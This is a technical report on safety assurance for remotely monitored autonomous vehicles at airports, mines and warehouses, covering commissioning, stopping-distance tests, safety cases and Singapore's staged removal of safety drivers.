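# Safety assurance for remotely monitored autonomous ground vehicles: commissioning, telemetry and performance metrics

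## What are these vehicles, and what makes an environment controlled?

In this report, an autonomous vehicle is a ground vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes itself for a whole task. Robotaxis on city streets are the familiar kind, but mines, airports, ports, farms and warehouses also use driverless vehicles, and at these sites someone controls the ground they run on. A mine manager or an airport company, for example, can close a road, lower a speed limit, put up a fence or turn a visitor away. Staff in a control room monitor the vehicles over a data link and can usually stop one or tell it to continue.

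Autonomous vehicles have a longer record in mining than at airports. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), an Australian white paper, reports 183 fleets of autonomous or semi-autonomous machines up to 2022, 44% of them in Australia, with surface haul trucks among the most common types. More than 70 driverless vehicles work at Tianshan airport in Xinjiang, but the reporter 孔 (2026), in *无人驾驶先在机场上班了*, estimated that across airports generally, perhaps one or two working vehicles in a hundred are driverless.

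### Four working examples

A baggage tractor pulls a string of carts between a baggage hall and the aircraft stands, or between terminals. Driverless tractors had entered service at Tokyo's Haneda and Narita airports by December 2025, according to MLIT's *空港制限区域内における搬送用車両の自動運転レベル４が実用化！* (2025), a notice from Japan's transport ministry. The Narita model, the EZTow, runs at up to 15 km/h in autonomous mode, according to *A TractEasy solution*, from its developer, EasyMile. Singapore's trial rules suggest similar speeds. CAAS's *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025), from the country's aviation regulator, accepts either 700 km or 35 hours of daytime driving, which works out at 20 km/h.

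These tractors share the airside, the restricted part of an airport where aircraft park and move, with aircraft, human-driven vehicles and people on foot. The airport approves their routes and sets the driving rules. After staged trials, two driverless tractors now carry bags between terminals at Changi in Singapore, which has also painted zones for them on the ground, according to ACI Asia-Pacific's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous tractors* (2026). Haneda's equipment includes signals for junctions where driverless and crewed vehicles mix, and cameras for hard-to-see spots, according to Japan Aviation Hub's *NEC receives order for Tokyo Haneda's autonomous vehicle control equipment*.

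A mine haul truck takes ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, and its speed depends on the road. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, gives crewed trucks on a 10% slope limits of 16 km/h approaching the crest and 20 km/h descending. Above 25 km/h, the electric braking can no longer slow a loaded truck. The same braking limit applies to driverless trucks, though trucks go faster on flat ground.

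At mines, water carts, graders and light vehicles share the roads with autonomous trucks, and people come on foot to inspect and repair. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine, 78 converted trucks follow a virtual map and exchange data with support vehicles and with an operations centre 1,100 km away in Perth, according to Construction Equipment's *Roy Hill Mine Reaches Full Autonomous Conversion*. Mine managers have more options for controlling traffic than airports do because they can design their own roads. Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), suggests considering separate roads for crewed light vehicles.

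Driverless warehouse trucks vary more in form. *Off-Highway Automated Vehicles*, a British code of practice (Guy, Wilford and colleagues, 2021), describes one that drives along the floor, climbs the racking and fetches containers. The EZTow also does the simpler job of towing, indoors and outdoors, with the same top speed of 15 km/h. It can take jobs from warehouse management software and navigates without magnetic tape or reflectors. Order pickers and forklift drivers work around such machines, as do visiting lorry drivers who may never have seen one. The warehouse manager controls doors, aisle layout and key cards, but has less control over whether somebody leaves a pallet in an aisle.

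The fourth example is a low-speed shuttle that carries people. *Trialling of Autonomous Platforms*, a fact sheet from Singapore's defence technology agency, DSTA, describes a nine-seat shuttle with a top speed of 18 km/h and eight lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Changi will try shuttles for airside workers, according to *Automated & autonomous vehicles* from Singapore's Ministry of Transport. A site manager can fix a shuttle's route, stops and speed, but cannot completely separate it from pedestrians because passengers have to walk up to it.

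Speed is a poor guide to how much harm these vehicles can do, because their masses differ so much. The shuttle weighs 2,400 kg empty. A large haul truck might plausibly weigh 400 tonnes loaded, and at 20 km/h it would have about 200 times the kinetic energy of the empty shuttle at 18 km/h.

### One journey, from sensing to braking

A baggage tractor may be driving along an airside road when a worker walks out from behind a cargo loader parked at the edge and into the tractor's path.

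The tractor's software needs an accurate position, which is harder to get on the apron, the paved area where aircraft park, than on a street. The apron lacks continuous lane lines, and aircraft taking off and landing can disturb satellite signals. 孔 reports that the vehicles at Tianshan therefore have at least six positioning methods. A geofence, a digital boundary, limits where they may go.

Lidar and cameras detect the worker. Software classifies the object as a person, predicts where that person will be over the next few seconds and compares that prediction with the tractor's path. It then sends a command to the brake actuator, the component that turns the command into motion. At Tianshan the system also checks whether the command slowed the vehicle, and a second mechanism takes over if it did not.

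The stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 15 km/h, or 4.2 m/s, with an assumed delay of half a second and an assumed deceleration of 2 m/s², the tractor stops in 6.4 m. If someone in a control room had to notice the worker on a video feed and press a button, and this took two seconds longer, the distance would grow to 14.8 m, not counting any network delay. This is a strong reason to keep the whole loop from lidar to brake on board the tractor.

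While this loop runs, the tractor sends the control centre telemetry, which is data on the vehicle's state, faults and surroundings. Some of this data comes from health monitoring, the automatic checks that sensors, actuators, computers and network links still work within limits. Under CAAS guidance, the control centre should be able to alert staff immediately to a malfunction or a departure from the route. The remote operator is a person off the vehicle who monitors it and may stop, release or instruct it. In the example, the operator learns of the stop as it happens or just afterwards. If the worker walks on, the tractor can continue. If a fallen suitcase blocks the lane, the operator may send a command to proceed or to stop the mission. In Singapore, the vehicle should carry out the command only after assessing it as safe.

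A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place, that a vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot continue safely. The suitable place depends on the vehicle and the fault. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body, gives the examples of a highway vehicle with a minor sensor fault, which might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a low-speed shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might halt at once. Loss of the data link can also trigger a stop. When a communications trailer failed at one Western Australian mine, two haul trucks stopped where they were, as their protocol required, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. An immediate halt is easy to design, but on an apron it can leave a tractor in the way of an aircraft.

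### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

Control-room job titles hide real differences in what people do. BSI separates three activities, all of them beyond line of sight of the vehicle:

- Remote monitoring is continual oversight of one or more vehicles.
- Remote assistance is the supply of information or advice, such as a new goal for a vehicle that cannot finish its trip. It excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention.
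- Remote driving is steering, braking, accelerating or releasing a brake from a distance. Any one of these is enough.

The definition of remote driving also covers watching the driving environment in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. An employee is therefore driving remotely if the site relies on them to press a stop button quickly to prevent collisions, even on a shift when nobody presses it. If the vehicle can keep itself safe, the same employee watching the same screens is monitoring.

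Real jobs can fit more than one of these categories. CAAS defines a remote operator as someone who provides remote assistance, and the rule that the vehicle checks each command first fits that definition. But the same guidance requires that the remote operator be able to switch off autonomous mode at any time, particularly in hazardous situations beyond the vehicle's capabilities. If a site relies on the operator to prevent a collision by doing so, the operator is a remote driver, regardless of what the contract says.

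The classification also affects the statistics. From here on, an intervention is any action by a safety driver or a remote operator that overrides or redirects the vehicle. A safety driver is a trained person on board who watches the vehicle and can take control. BSI counts only the safety driver's overrides as interventions, so a site that uses its definition will leave remote stops out of its intervention count.

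### What "controlled" means

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives "controlled environments" a specific meaning in *Testing and Demonstrating Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems* (Bulletin 25-02, May 2025). The bulletin sets out where airport sponsors, the owners of airports with federal grant obligations, should allow testing and demonstrations. Controlled environments include aprons, aircraft gate areas, parking areas, remote areas and landside areas (those before security). The FAA excludes active movement areas, which are the runways, taxiways and other surfaces that aircraft use for taxiing, take-off and landing, apart from loading aprons and aircraft parking areas. It also excludes safety areas and object free areas, which airports keep clear to protect aircraft.

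The FAA calls an environment controlled when lower speeds and less congestion reduce the risk of an accident during testing. A footnote in the bulletin makes clear that the term has nothing to do with air traffic control, so a runway at an airport with a tower doesn't qualify just because a vehicle needs a controller's permission to enter it.

An apron is still a busy workplace. Aircraft move across it and always have right of way over vehicles. Baggage crews, fuel trucks and other vehicles work close by, and the FAA wants a human monitor in or near any driverless vehicle that operates around moving aircraft or people who are not part of the test. Landside areas may be open to the public. A controlled environment is therefore a less dangerous place to test, but the sponsor still has to find out who and what will be there.

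Mining regulators define an autonomous operating zone, a designated area in which machines may run in autonomous mode. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) warns against assuming that such a zone is free of people, because workers enter to inspect the workplace, repair machines, maintain roads and change shifts on crewed equipment. The regulator treats a single death as the maximum reasonable consequence of an unintended encounter between an operating machine and one person.

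A controlled environment can be defined more broadly, to fit all four vehicles, as a site whose manager can restrict access, routes, speed and traffic, though people and other vehicles may still be present. The restriction needed depends on the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of places, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which its designers meant it to operate. Somebody has to compare the ODD with the site's actual conditions. Guy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can detect static objects and stop, but cannot detect moving people or vehicles. This may be acceptable if an access control system keeps people and other traffic out. Otherwise, another automated system or a person must detect them.

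A fence can make up for a missing capability in the vehicle, but the site's safety then depends on the fence. Some barriers are weaker than they look on a plan. A geofence can trigger a vehicle's emergency brakes at the boundary, but a person may walk across it without noticing, as Guy and colleagues point out. People may also be unaware of features on the control system's map. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless truck and a crewed water cart at a junction that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground.

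### Who is responsible, and what each party can observe

The developer designs the vehicle or adapts an existing one. It has the software, the sensor specifications and its own test results, but relies mainly on others for information about the site. The vehicle operator runs the fleet day to day. It sees the live telemetry, alarms, interventions and the defects that staff find in daily checks, but may not be able to tell why the software behaved as it did. The site operator, such as an airport company, sees the layout, the works and the traffic, including other firms' vehicles. A regulator mostly sees what the rules require the others to report.

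Under Singapore's rules, vehicle operators should send the airport a standard set of safety data every month. The airport looks for trends in the data and proposes safety indicators and targets. CAAS, the regulator, approves these and may also ask for a demonstration on site. At a mine, the vehicle operator and the site operator are often the same company, so the Department of Mines and Petroleum divides duties between system builders and system operators. Builders should tell operators about residual risks, those that remain after the design work. Operators should report and investigate incidents in consultation with the builder. An incident is a collision, route departure or other event that the site's rules require staff to report, so the definition varies somewhat between sites.

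No party has all the relevant information, which is one practical reason for writing a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The stated use and place matter to anyone buying a vehicle with a good record elsewhere, because evidence from one site may not apply to another. Guy and colleagues noted in 2021 that most off-highway vehicles had no standards for development or approval for sale, which left much of the burden on the organisations operating them. Where a full safety case is not feasible, they recommend at least a recorded risk assessment.

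Much of the first safety evidence comes from commissioning, the inspections, tests and approvals that take a vehicle system from installation to service at a particular site. Later evidence accumulates with exposure, the distance, hours or task cycles over which events are counted. The choice of unit matters because a tractor that spends half its shift docking with a cargo loader covers few kilometres while doing some of its most delicate work. For such tasks, CAAS counts cycles as well as kilometres or hours. Roy Hill's trucks had travelled around 6 million km when Construction Equipment reported on them, but that driving was on haul roads and provides very little evidence about encounters with a worker stepping out from behind a cargo loader.

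## What is checked before the vehicle meets live traffic?

Commissioning starts long before a vehicle arrives on site and ends when an authorised person accepts the system for service. In practice the steps overlap, and a failed test can send a project back two or three steps. The order below broadly follows the German engineers' association (VDI) guideline on introducing automated guided vehicles, which goes from site preparation to commissioning, a test run and acceptance.

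| Step | Record it leaves | Main hazard it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Risk register | A dangerous situation that nobody planned for |
| Site survey | Checked survey data, radio coverage, slopes and surfaces | A digital map that does not match the ground |
| Routes and zones | Zone plan, traffic rules, signs | People and other vehicles in the machine's path |
| Factory tests | Certificates and performance specifications | Faults in design or manufacture |
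| Installation | Checklists and a log of settings | Wrong settings or incompatible site equipment |
| Site acceptance tests | Results by software version, list of defects | A vehicle that worked at the factory but does not work here |
| Staff training | Written assessments of competence | People who misread the machine or work around it |
| Sign-off | Approvals, with conditions and open defects | Service that starts with a known fault and no owner for it |

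Most of these records appear in a 2015 mining code, still in use, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum. A mine may use another method that is at least as safe, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry in an Australian government directory for businesses, presents the code as a way to comply with work health and safety law. The code itself cites an older statute, the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, so anyone relying on its legal references should check them first.

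The code does not apply to remote operations centres. This is an awkward gap for a mine like Roy Hill, which runs its trucks from Perth. However, the plan a mine submits to the regulator must cover the central control room.

### Hazard analysis

Under the code, system builders and operators both take part in the first risk assessment of the site. The code suggests several methods for this assessment. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the system part by part and asks what would happen if, for example, a message arrived late or not at all. In a layers of protection analysis, the team examines the independent safeguards between a fault and an injury. If a collision warning and an emergency brake both depend on the same lidar, they count as one safeguard against a lidar fault.

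Many of the risks the code lists have little to do with broken equipment, such as somebody forgetting to load the latest survey plan, overriding an alarm, or restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it. The code also lists unmarked junctions like the one where the truck and the water cart collided.

A machine can be dangerous even when every part works. For example, a lidar may meet its specification and still miss a person lying on the ground. Engineers call protection against this kind of hazard "safety of the intended functionality". *Earth moving machinery*, an ISO committee draft, would set principles for it that also apply to existing systems adapted to a new ODD. A separate series of standards covers faults.

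When a hazard involves both the machine and the site, the manufacturer and the operator can each easily assume the other has dealt with it. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore sets out a risk assessment for each party. VDI has also revised its safety guideline for automated guided vehicles to separate the manufacturer's obligations from the operator's.

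At a mine, the results go into the risk register, which lists the location of each autonomous area, the incidents that could happen, their likelihood and consequences, and the controls. According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum, an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as people could reasonably expect a conventional operation with crewed machines to be, even when contact with the main control system is lost.

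### Survey, routes and zones

Mine planners should verify survey data before they design roads from it. The survey also has to cover the radio network. The code's checklist includes latency, bandwidth, packet loss and the time a vehicle takes to switch between wireless cells. A technician can drive the route with a logging radio to find where the link drops, before lost connections stop trucks in operation.

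The next step is to compare the site with the vehicle's ODD. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, proposes the term "target operating domain" (TOD) for the real place where a vehicle will work, including its exact route or area. The TOD may not match the ODD. For example, if the ODD allows slopes of up to 5% and the survey finds a loading ramp of 7%, the operator has to change the route, restrict the vehicle or justify the mismatch.

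HORIBA MIRA's report covers electric pods and shuttles of up to 3.5 tonnes and 20 mph that use public roads for at least part of their route. Under its approach, a developer could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes after testing the vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry. Streets vary far more than warehouses do, so the case for testing on site is weaker for a warehouse, but one unusual ramp or blind corner can still make tests from another building irrelevant.

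For warehouse trucks, the main standard is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), usually known by its number, ISO 3691-4. A mandatory annex covers preparation of the operating zone, the defined area in which a truck works. The standard distinguishes several kinds of space:

- A confined zone is an enclosed area that is meant to keep everyone out.
- A restricted zone is an enclosed area that is meant to keep unauthorised people out.
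- An operating hazard zone is a part of the operating zone where the truck could endanger a person, such as a load transfer area or a place with little clearance.
- A public zone is open to people with no training, instruction or awareness of the trucks.

The type of zone affects what the commissioning team has to test. In a confined zone, the team should test the fence and gates as carefully as the truck. In an aisle that the truck shares with order pickers, the tests of person detection matter much more.

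ISO 3691-4 does not cover remotely controlled trucks, or the additional hazards of public zones, public roads, extreme climates and freezers. It sets requirements for trucks that tow trailers, but not for the trailers. The standard therefore covers only part of what a baggage tractor does when it pulls carts across a freezing apron, and it largely excludes a shuttle for untrained visitors.

These gaps will probably remain, because the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), lists the same exclusions in its scope. The draft is dated June 2026 and was open for comment until 9 September. ISO marked the 2023 edition for revision in December 2023, but it is still the published version.

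Mining machines have a separate standard, ISO 17757, which covers the machines and their supporting systems and infrastructure, but not remote control, which falls under ISO 15817. Western Australia's code listed ISO 17757 as under development in 2015. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), in 2024.

Neither standard specifies the road layout for a particular site. Mine planners decide where to put fuel bays, workshops and meal rooms, and if they put a meal room inside the autonomous area, people will pass through the gate on every shift. WorkSafe WA's code of practice, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, gives guidance on traffic management plans and the design and maintenance of haul roads (web page updated August 2026).

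### Factory tests and installation

At the factory, the builder can repeat a test many times and try dangerous faults with nobody nearby. If the customer is a mine, the builder should provide assurance about electromagnetic compatibility (whether electrical equipment disturbs the machine or the machine disturbs it), the control system's safety functions and the base machine's performance. KION Group's *Driverless Transport Systems Being Put to the Test*, a truck maker's account of its own work, describes a 700 m² test area where engineers spend "countless hours" looking for errors before series production. An area of that size helps engineers find software bugs, but it cannot reproduce a customer's ramps, gaps in radio coverage and visiting lorry drivers.

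ISO 3691-4 treats the emergency stop and the detection of people as separate protective measures. A person operates the emergency stop by hand, so it helps only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the control. Detection has to work without anyone's help. The truck may have a bumper that stops it on contact, or a "virtual bumper", a sensor such as a laser scanner that can stop the truck or change its speed or path before contact. The standard includes tests for the detection of people and a clause on avoiding automatic restart, in which a truck sets off again without outside input.

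A site needs more evidence than a certificate for the truck. According to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021), the safety of an automated guided vehicle under ISO 3691-4 depends on the operating environment, the hazards and whether the protection systems are implemented correctly. The manufacturer usually has little control over the operating environment.

Installation connects the builder's vehicle to equipment that the site supplies, which at a mine may include servers, radios, Wi-Fi and the positioning system. The Department of Mines and Petroleum assigns the builder to set requirements for these components and the operator to audit the components against them. This division is sensible because the builder cannot vouch for a radio mast it has never seen, and the operator may not know how much delay the truck's software tolerates.

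Settings also need protection, because a technician who shortens a detection zone to stop nuisance braking can quickly undo a safety function. The code therefore recommends restricting who can change settings, approving each change beforehand and logging it afterwards.

Early tests should take place in a separate or isolated area, because commissioning creates hazards of its own. Engineers may have to cause a fault deliberately, and technicians may be on board a truck that normally carries no one. For new plant, the code recommends starting small and simple and building up capacity gradually.

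### Acceptance tests on site

The code divides the commissioning test plan into tests of safety systems, operational performance and integration with other systems. The builder recommends the test procedures, and each result should be traceable to a system version. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists an acceptance guideline for automated guided vehicles that begins with the vehicle and ends with a test run of the system.

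Stopping distance makes a good example, because a test can be accurate and still lead to an unsafe setting. Suppose a warehouse truck travels at 2 m/s and its brakes act 0.4 s after a sensor detects a person. With the formula used earlier and a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² on dry concrete:

d = 2 × 0.4 + 2²/(2 × 1.0) = 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 m

If the deceleration drops to 0.6 m/s² on a wet floor:

d = 2 × 0.4 + 2²/(2 × 0.6) = 0.8 + 3.3 = 4.1 m

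An engineer who tested only on dry concrete might set the detection zone at 3.0 m, and the truck would pass its acceptance test. On the wet floor, it would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reached a person standing at the edge of that zone. The engineer could lengthen the zone, or limit the truck to 1.6 m/s in the wet to bring the stopping distance back to 2.8 m.

Like water, a downhill slope or added mass can lengthen the stop. The next table uses the same speed and delay but adds either a 3% downhill slope or unbraked carts that double the total mass without adding braking force.

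| Condition | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 1.0 m/s² | 2.8 m |
| Dry, 3% downhill | 0.71 m/s² | 3.6 m |
| Wet and level | 0.6 m/s² | 4.1 m |
| Dry and level, with unbraked carts | 0.5 m/s² | 4.8 m |
| Wet, 3% downhill | 0.31 m/s² | 7.3 m |

These figures are for a person standing still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s would cover another 3.8 m in the 2.4 s the truck needs to stop on a dry, level floor. However, a long detection zone may stop the truck for every pallet corner in a narrow aisle, and staff will soon want to shorten the zone. The test sheet should record the load, slope, floor condition, speed and software version next to the distance, so that people can later tell which conditions the result covers.

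The network needs a similar test. HORIBA MIRA recommends that a vehicle using wireless data stay safe when the signals disappear or arrive corrupted. A tester can cut the link while the vehicle is moving and see how it responds. Corrupted data is harder to test because a message can be wrong in many ways.

Pass and fail are not enough to describe some test results. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into its path, there is no collision, and a careless tester may count the run as a success. HORIBA MIRA wants testers to record it as a near miss. This makes testing more efficient, because a run can reveal a flaw without a collision.

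### Training and sign-off

Staff have to learn the system before it goes live, which is difficult when the site has no working system to learn on. The code suggests using the supplier's specialists and facilities. Everyone on site should get general awareness training and know how to recognise a machine that isn't behaving as intended. A documented assessment of competence is mandatory.

A fire crew that enters an autonomous area without isolating it could be in more danger from the trucks than from the fire. The code calls for procedures to isolate all or part of the area and shut down the machines. A member of the autonomous mining team should brief emergency crews and may have to escort them. The site should test its emergency plans with tabletop exercises and practical drills.

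At sign-off, the builder, the operator, the regulator and anyone else with a stake in the decision give formal approval. In Western Australia, a company proposing a new mine must submit a project management plan. The Department of Mines and Petroleum treats introducing autonomy at an existing mine as a substantial change that needs an addendum to the plan. The plan covers commissioning, training, emergency response, the system's limitations and how the company will investigate failures.

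Few systems reach this point without open defects, and the code calls for a formal process to manage them. A site might accept the truck from the worked example for use only on dry floors, with a lower speed limit, until the supplier has fixed the problem on wet floors. Somebody then has to be responsible for those restrictions and tell the shift supervisors about them.

Acceptance also has commercial consequences. The German acceptance guideline covers guarantees and the transfer of risk as well as technical tests. A supplier may want the buyer to sign so that the risk passes to the buyer, and a buyer who has already promised savings may be glad to sign. These incentives are a good reason to agree on the pass criteria before anyone sees the results.

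Sign-off may also permit only supervised driving at first, with a safety driver on board for a set distance or time.

### Building a safety case

By now the project has a risk register, survey data, certificates, test sheets and training records. A safety case explains why this evidence demonstrates acceptable safety. HORIBA MIRA warns that without an argument to connect it, the evidence is a mass of disjointed information, and nobody can see the gaps.

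HORIBA MIRA decided against recommending a fixed list of approval tests for autonomous vehicles because the technology is changing quickly and there is no standard method for assuring its safety. A list written for today's shuttles might miss the typical failure of next year's design. Crash protection changes more slowly, so regulators can set the same tests for every car.

A fixed list still has advantages. An inspector can compare a measurement with a limit, a small company knows in advance what it must do, and buyers can compare two products directly. A safety case requires an inspector who can judge an argument. The two approaches can be combined. For example, results from the fixed person-detection tests in ISO 3691-4 can serve as evidence in a safety case.

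HORIBA MIRA divides the work between two safety cases, though one company may write both. The manufacturer's case begins with the vehicle's capabilities, its ODD and the behaviours it needs there. It identifies hazards inside the ODD and at its boundary, then sets safety requirements to deal with them. The operator's case covers the actual site, including how well the TOD fits the ODD, tests on representative routes, maintenance and staff procedures.

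The manufacturer's case needs two kinds of test evidence. Verification shows that the vehicle meets each safety requirement, and validation shows that it behaves acceptably regardless of the requirements, for instance through extended driving on the route or tests across a wide range of scenarios. If the requirement is "stop within 3.0 m on dry concrete", the truck in the worked example passes verification, but validation on a wet day would show that the requirement was too narrow.

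A common way to set out the argument is Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. For the warehouse truck, part of it might read like this:

- **Main claim:** The truck will not hit a person standing in aisle 4.
- **Supporting claim:** It detects the person at 3.0 m or more. The evidence is the detection test.
- **Supporting claim:** It stops within 2.8 m. The evidence is the braking test.
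- **Assumption:** The floor is dry and level, and the truck is not pulling carts.

The assumption is the most useful line because it gives site staff something to check. If the roof leaks over aisle 4, the main claim no longer has support, even though both test results are still correct.

The full safety case may be too large for a regulator to examine. HORIBA MIRA therefore proposes giving the regulator a shorter safety case report and the right to see the rest. The regulator and the manufacturer would agree early in the process on the kinds of evidence the report needs. The detail required would depend on the risk, so a vehicle in a segregated lane would need less analysis than one on busy city streets. The regulator could also audit the company's safety management and arrange independent tests.

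### Can a safety case be written to persuade?

The people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle approved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI models, calls building a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning". Developers may try to show that their system is safe when they should be finding out whether it is, and a tractor supplier with a delivery date faces the same temptation.

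Criticism of safety cases predates its application to AI. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists existing criticisms, including confirmation bias (favouring information that fits existing beliefs), a lack of guidance on building a good argument, and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review effectively.

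One remedy is to do the hazard analysis early and build the safety argument from it. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) points out that hazard analysts try to show that hazards exist, which counteracts the wish to show that the system is safe. This works only if they finish the analysis before the launch date makes them less willing to find hazards.

Outside reviewers also help, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020) observes that they tend to come in only periodically and mostly near the end. It recommends searching systematically for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail, and recording each one with its answer. It also describes a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false. For the warehouse truck, someone would have to argue that it will hit a person in aisle 4. They would probably soon think of a wet floor, worn brakes, or a picker crouching behind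 a pallet.

HORIBA MIRA's audits and independent tests provide a further check, since a regulator's test driver has no stake in the argument. At many controlled sites no regulator will do this, but the operator can still ask someone from another site to write the case against the argument, and pay them whether or not the vehicle goes into service.

Returning to fixed tests would not remove the problem. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which takes its examples from small drones, lists as faulty the argument that a drone is safe because it has passed all standard safety tests. This argument leaves out contrary evidence, such as earlier failures in real conditions. Another faulty argument in the paper is that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no issues.

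## How is the safety driver removed in stages?

While a safety driver is on board, a collision-free record depends on both the vehicle and the driver. A tractor might cover thousands of kilometres without a collision only because the driver braked for it twice a week. A trial that aims to remove the driver therefore has to record what the driver did. It also has to test the control room that will take over part of the driver's job.

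CAAS sets out a procedure for removing the safety driver in stages in its airside circular, AC 139-7-7. The July 2025 revision added two test frameworks. Framework 1 is for vehicles with no safe record at another airport or on public roads. Framework 2 gives credit for such a record and should take less time. The circular is guidance, but an airport can follow it to show that it complies with Singapore's aerodrome regulations.

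### Five phases for a new vehicle

Framework 1 has one phase in a closed area and four on live routes. The figures below are minimum totals for day and night combined. An operator can meet either the distance or the hours, and only time in motion counts toward the hours. A task cycle is one run of a job done away from the roadway, such as loading or unloading a baggage container.

| Phase | Setting | Load or passengers | Remote operator | Distance | Moving hours | Task cycles | Heavy rain |
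|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Closed area | No | No | 1,000 km | 50 | 1,000 | None |
| 1 | Live routes | No | No | 2,500 km | 128 | 2,500 | 120 + 30 minutes, shared with phase 2 |
| 2 | Live routes | Yes | No | 27,500 km | 1,376 | 5,000 | Shared with phase 1 |
| 3 | Live routes | No | Yes | 5,000 km | 250 | 5,000 | 120 + 30 minutes, shared with phase 4 |
| 4 | Live routes | Yes | Yes | 5,000 km | 250 | 5,000 | Shared with phase 3 |

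The five phases total 41,000 km and 18,500 task cycles. The distances come from statistical modelling of how high the true incident rate could be even when no incidents have been recorded. The safety driver rides along in all five phases, including the two with a remote operator, and can leave only after phase 4.

The closed-area phase checks basic abilities and compliance with the rules. Developers often change the software to pass one test, and the vehicle may then no longer pass another that it passed earlier. For example, a developer might make the tractor less sensitive to small objects so that it doesn't brake for puddles, and it might then fail to brake for a dropped suitcase. CAAS therefore wants the vehicle to repeat the whole set of tests at least once after it passes the last one.

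The live phases then add difficulty gradually. Phase 1 introduces real traffic. Phase 2 adds the load and accounts for two-thirds of the total distance, which is sensible because a tractor towing unbraked carts needs much more room to stop. In phase 3 the load is removed while the remote operator starts work, and in phase 4 the vehicle runs its normal schedule with everything in place.

The tests should match the planned service hours. A tractor that will work only in daylight does not need the night tests, but if its operator later wants evening shifts, the tractor has to go through the relevant phases in the dark.

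The tractor also needs 120 minutes in rain of at least 3 mm per five minutes (36 mm an hour) and 30 minutes at 5 mm or more (60 mm an hour). Because heavy rain can't be scheduled, the tractor may move on to the next phase without this evidence. If the evidence is still missing after phase 4, the tractor can run without a safety driver in dry weather, but the driver has to come back on board when it is wet. A site may therefore stop using safety drivers on dry day shifts months before it can do so on wet night shifts.

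The minimum driving time in rain is short. Even if the two periods do not overlap, they total only 150 minutes, about 1/600 of the 1,504 moving hours in phases 1 and 2. At 20 km/h, that is 50 km of driving in heavy rain. That much driving could reveal a lidar that mistakes raindrops for obstacles, but it would probably miss a fault that appears only after water has seeped into a connector.

Framework 1 also allows a short trial. One tractor driving eight hours a day would need 172 days to complete phase 2, but ten tractors would need less than three weeks. The circular calls for varied weather and traffic, but Framework 1 sets no minimum number of weeks, and a three-week trial may cover only one airline timetable and no roadworks. The hours option also reduces the distance that slow vehicles cover. A tractor with a top speed of 15 km/h would cover at most 20,640 km in the 1,376 hours of phase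 2, a quarter less than the distance option requires.

Not every vehicle in a fleet has to do all of this. More than 20% of the first batch should go through the closed-area phase, and each vehicle should then log over 500 km or 25 hours in every live phase. For later batches of the same model and configuration, the table lists only closed-area tests on more than 10% of the vehicles, so a buyer of ten identical extra tractors would test at least two. This is reasonable for software, which is the same in every copy, but less so for hardware faults in a single vehicle, such as a badly fitted lidar bracket, which the daily checks have to catch.

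### What counts as a pass

In the closed area, the vehicle has to meet every relevant requirement at least three times, and its sensor and camera types must not change during the tests. For example, it should signal for at least three seconds before changing lane, stop no more than 1.5 m short of a stop line, and give way to aircraft that are taxiing, under tow or on pushback.

Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a vehicle that handles a manoeuvre correctly four times out of five has a 51% chance of getting it right three times in a row (0.8³). The closed-area phase can screen out vehicles with gross faults, but only the live phases can show whether a vehicle keeps performing correctly over time.

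On live routes without a remote operator, the vehicle has to comply with the requirements for the entire test period and meet three further conditions:

- **No contribution to an incident.** A parked tractor that another driver hits has probably not contributed. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag and the van behind runs into it, the case is less clear.
- **No intervention to prevent an incident.** If the safety driver or remote operator had to act to avert one, the vehicle fails even though nothing happened.
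- **No departure from the designated route.** A departure counts even if the vehicle hits nothing.

The wording changes in phase 4 to cover incidents attributable to the vehicle, the safety driver or the remote operator. By then the trial is assessing the whole operation, so a mistake in the control room also counts against it.

The intervention condition is the best one for separating the vehicle's record from the driver's, but it is also the hardest to apply. A safety driver who brakes when a worker steps out will rarely know whether the tractor was about to brake by itself. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the intervention was necessary, and a supplier will be tempted to classify a necessary one as precautionary.

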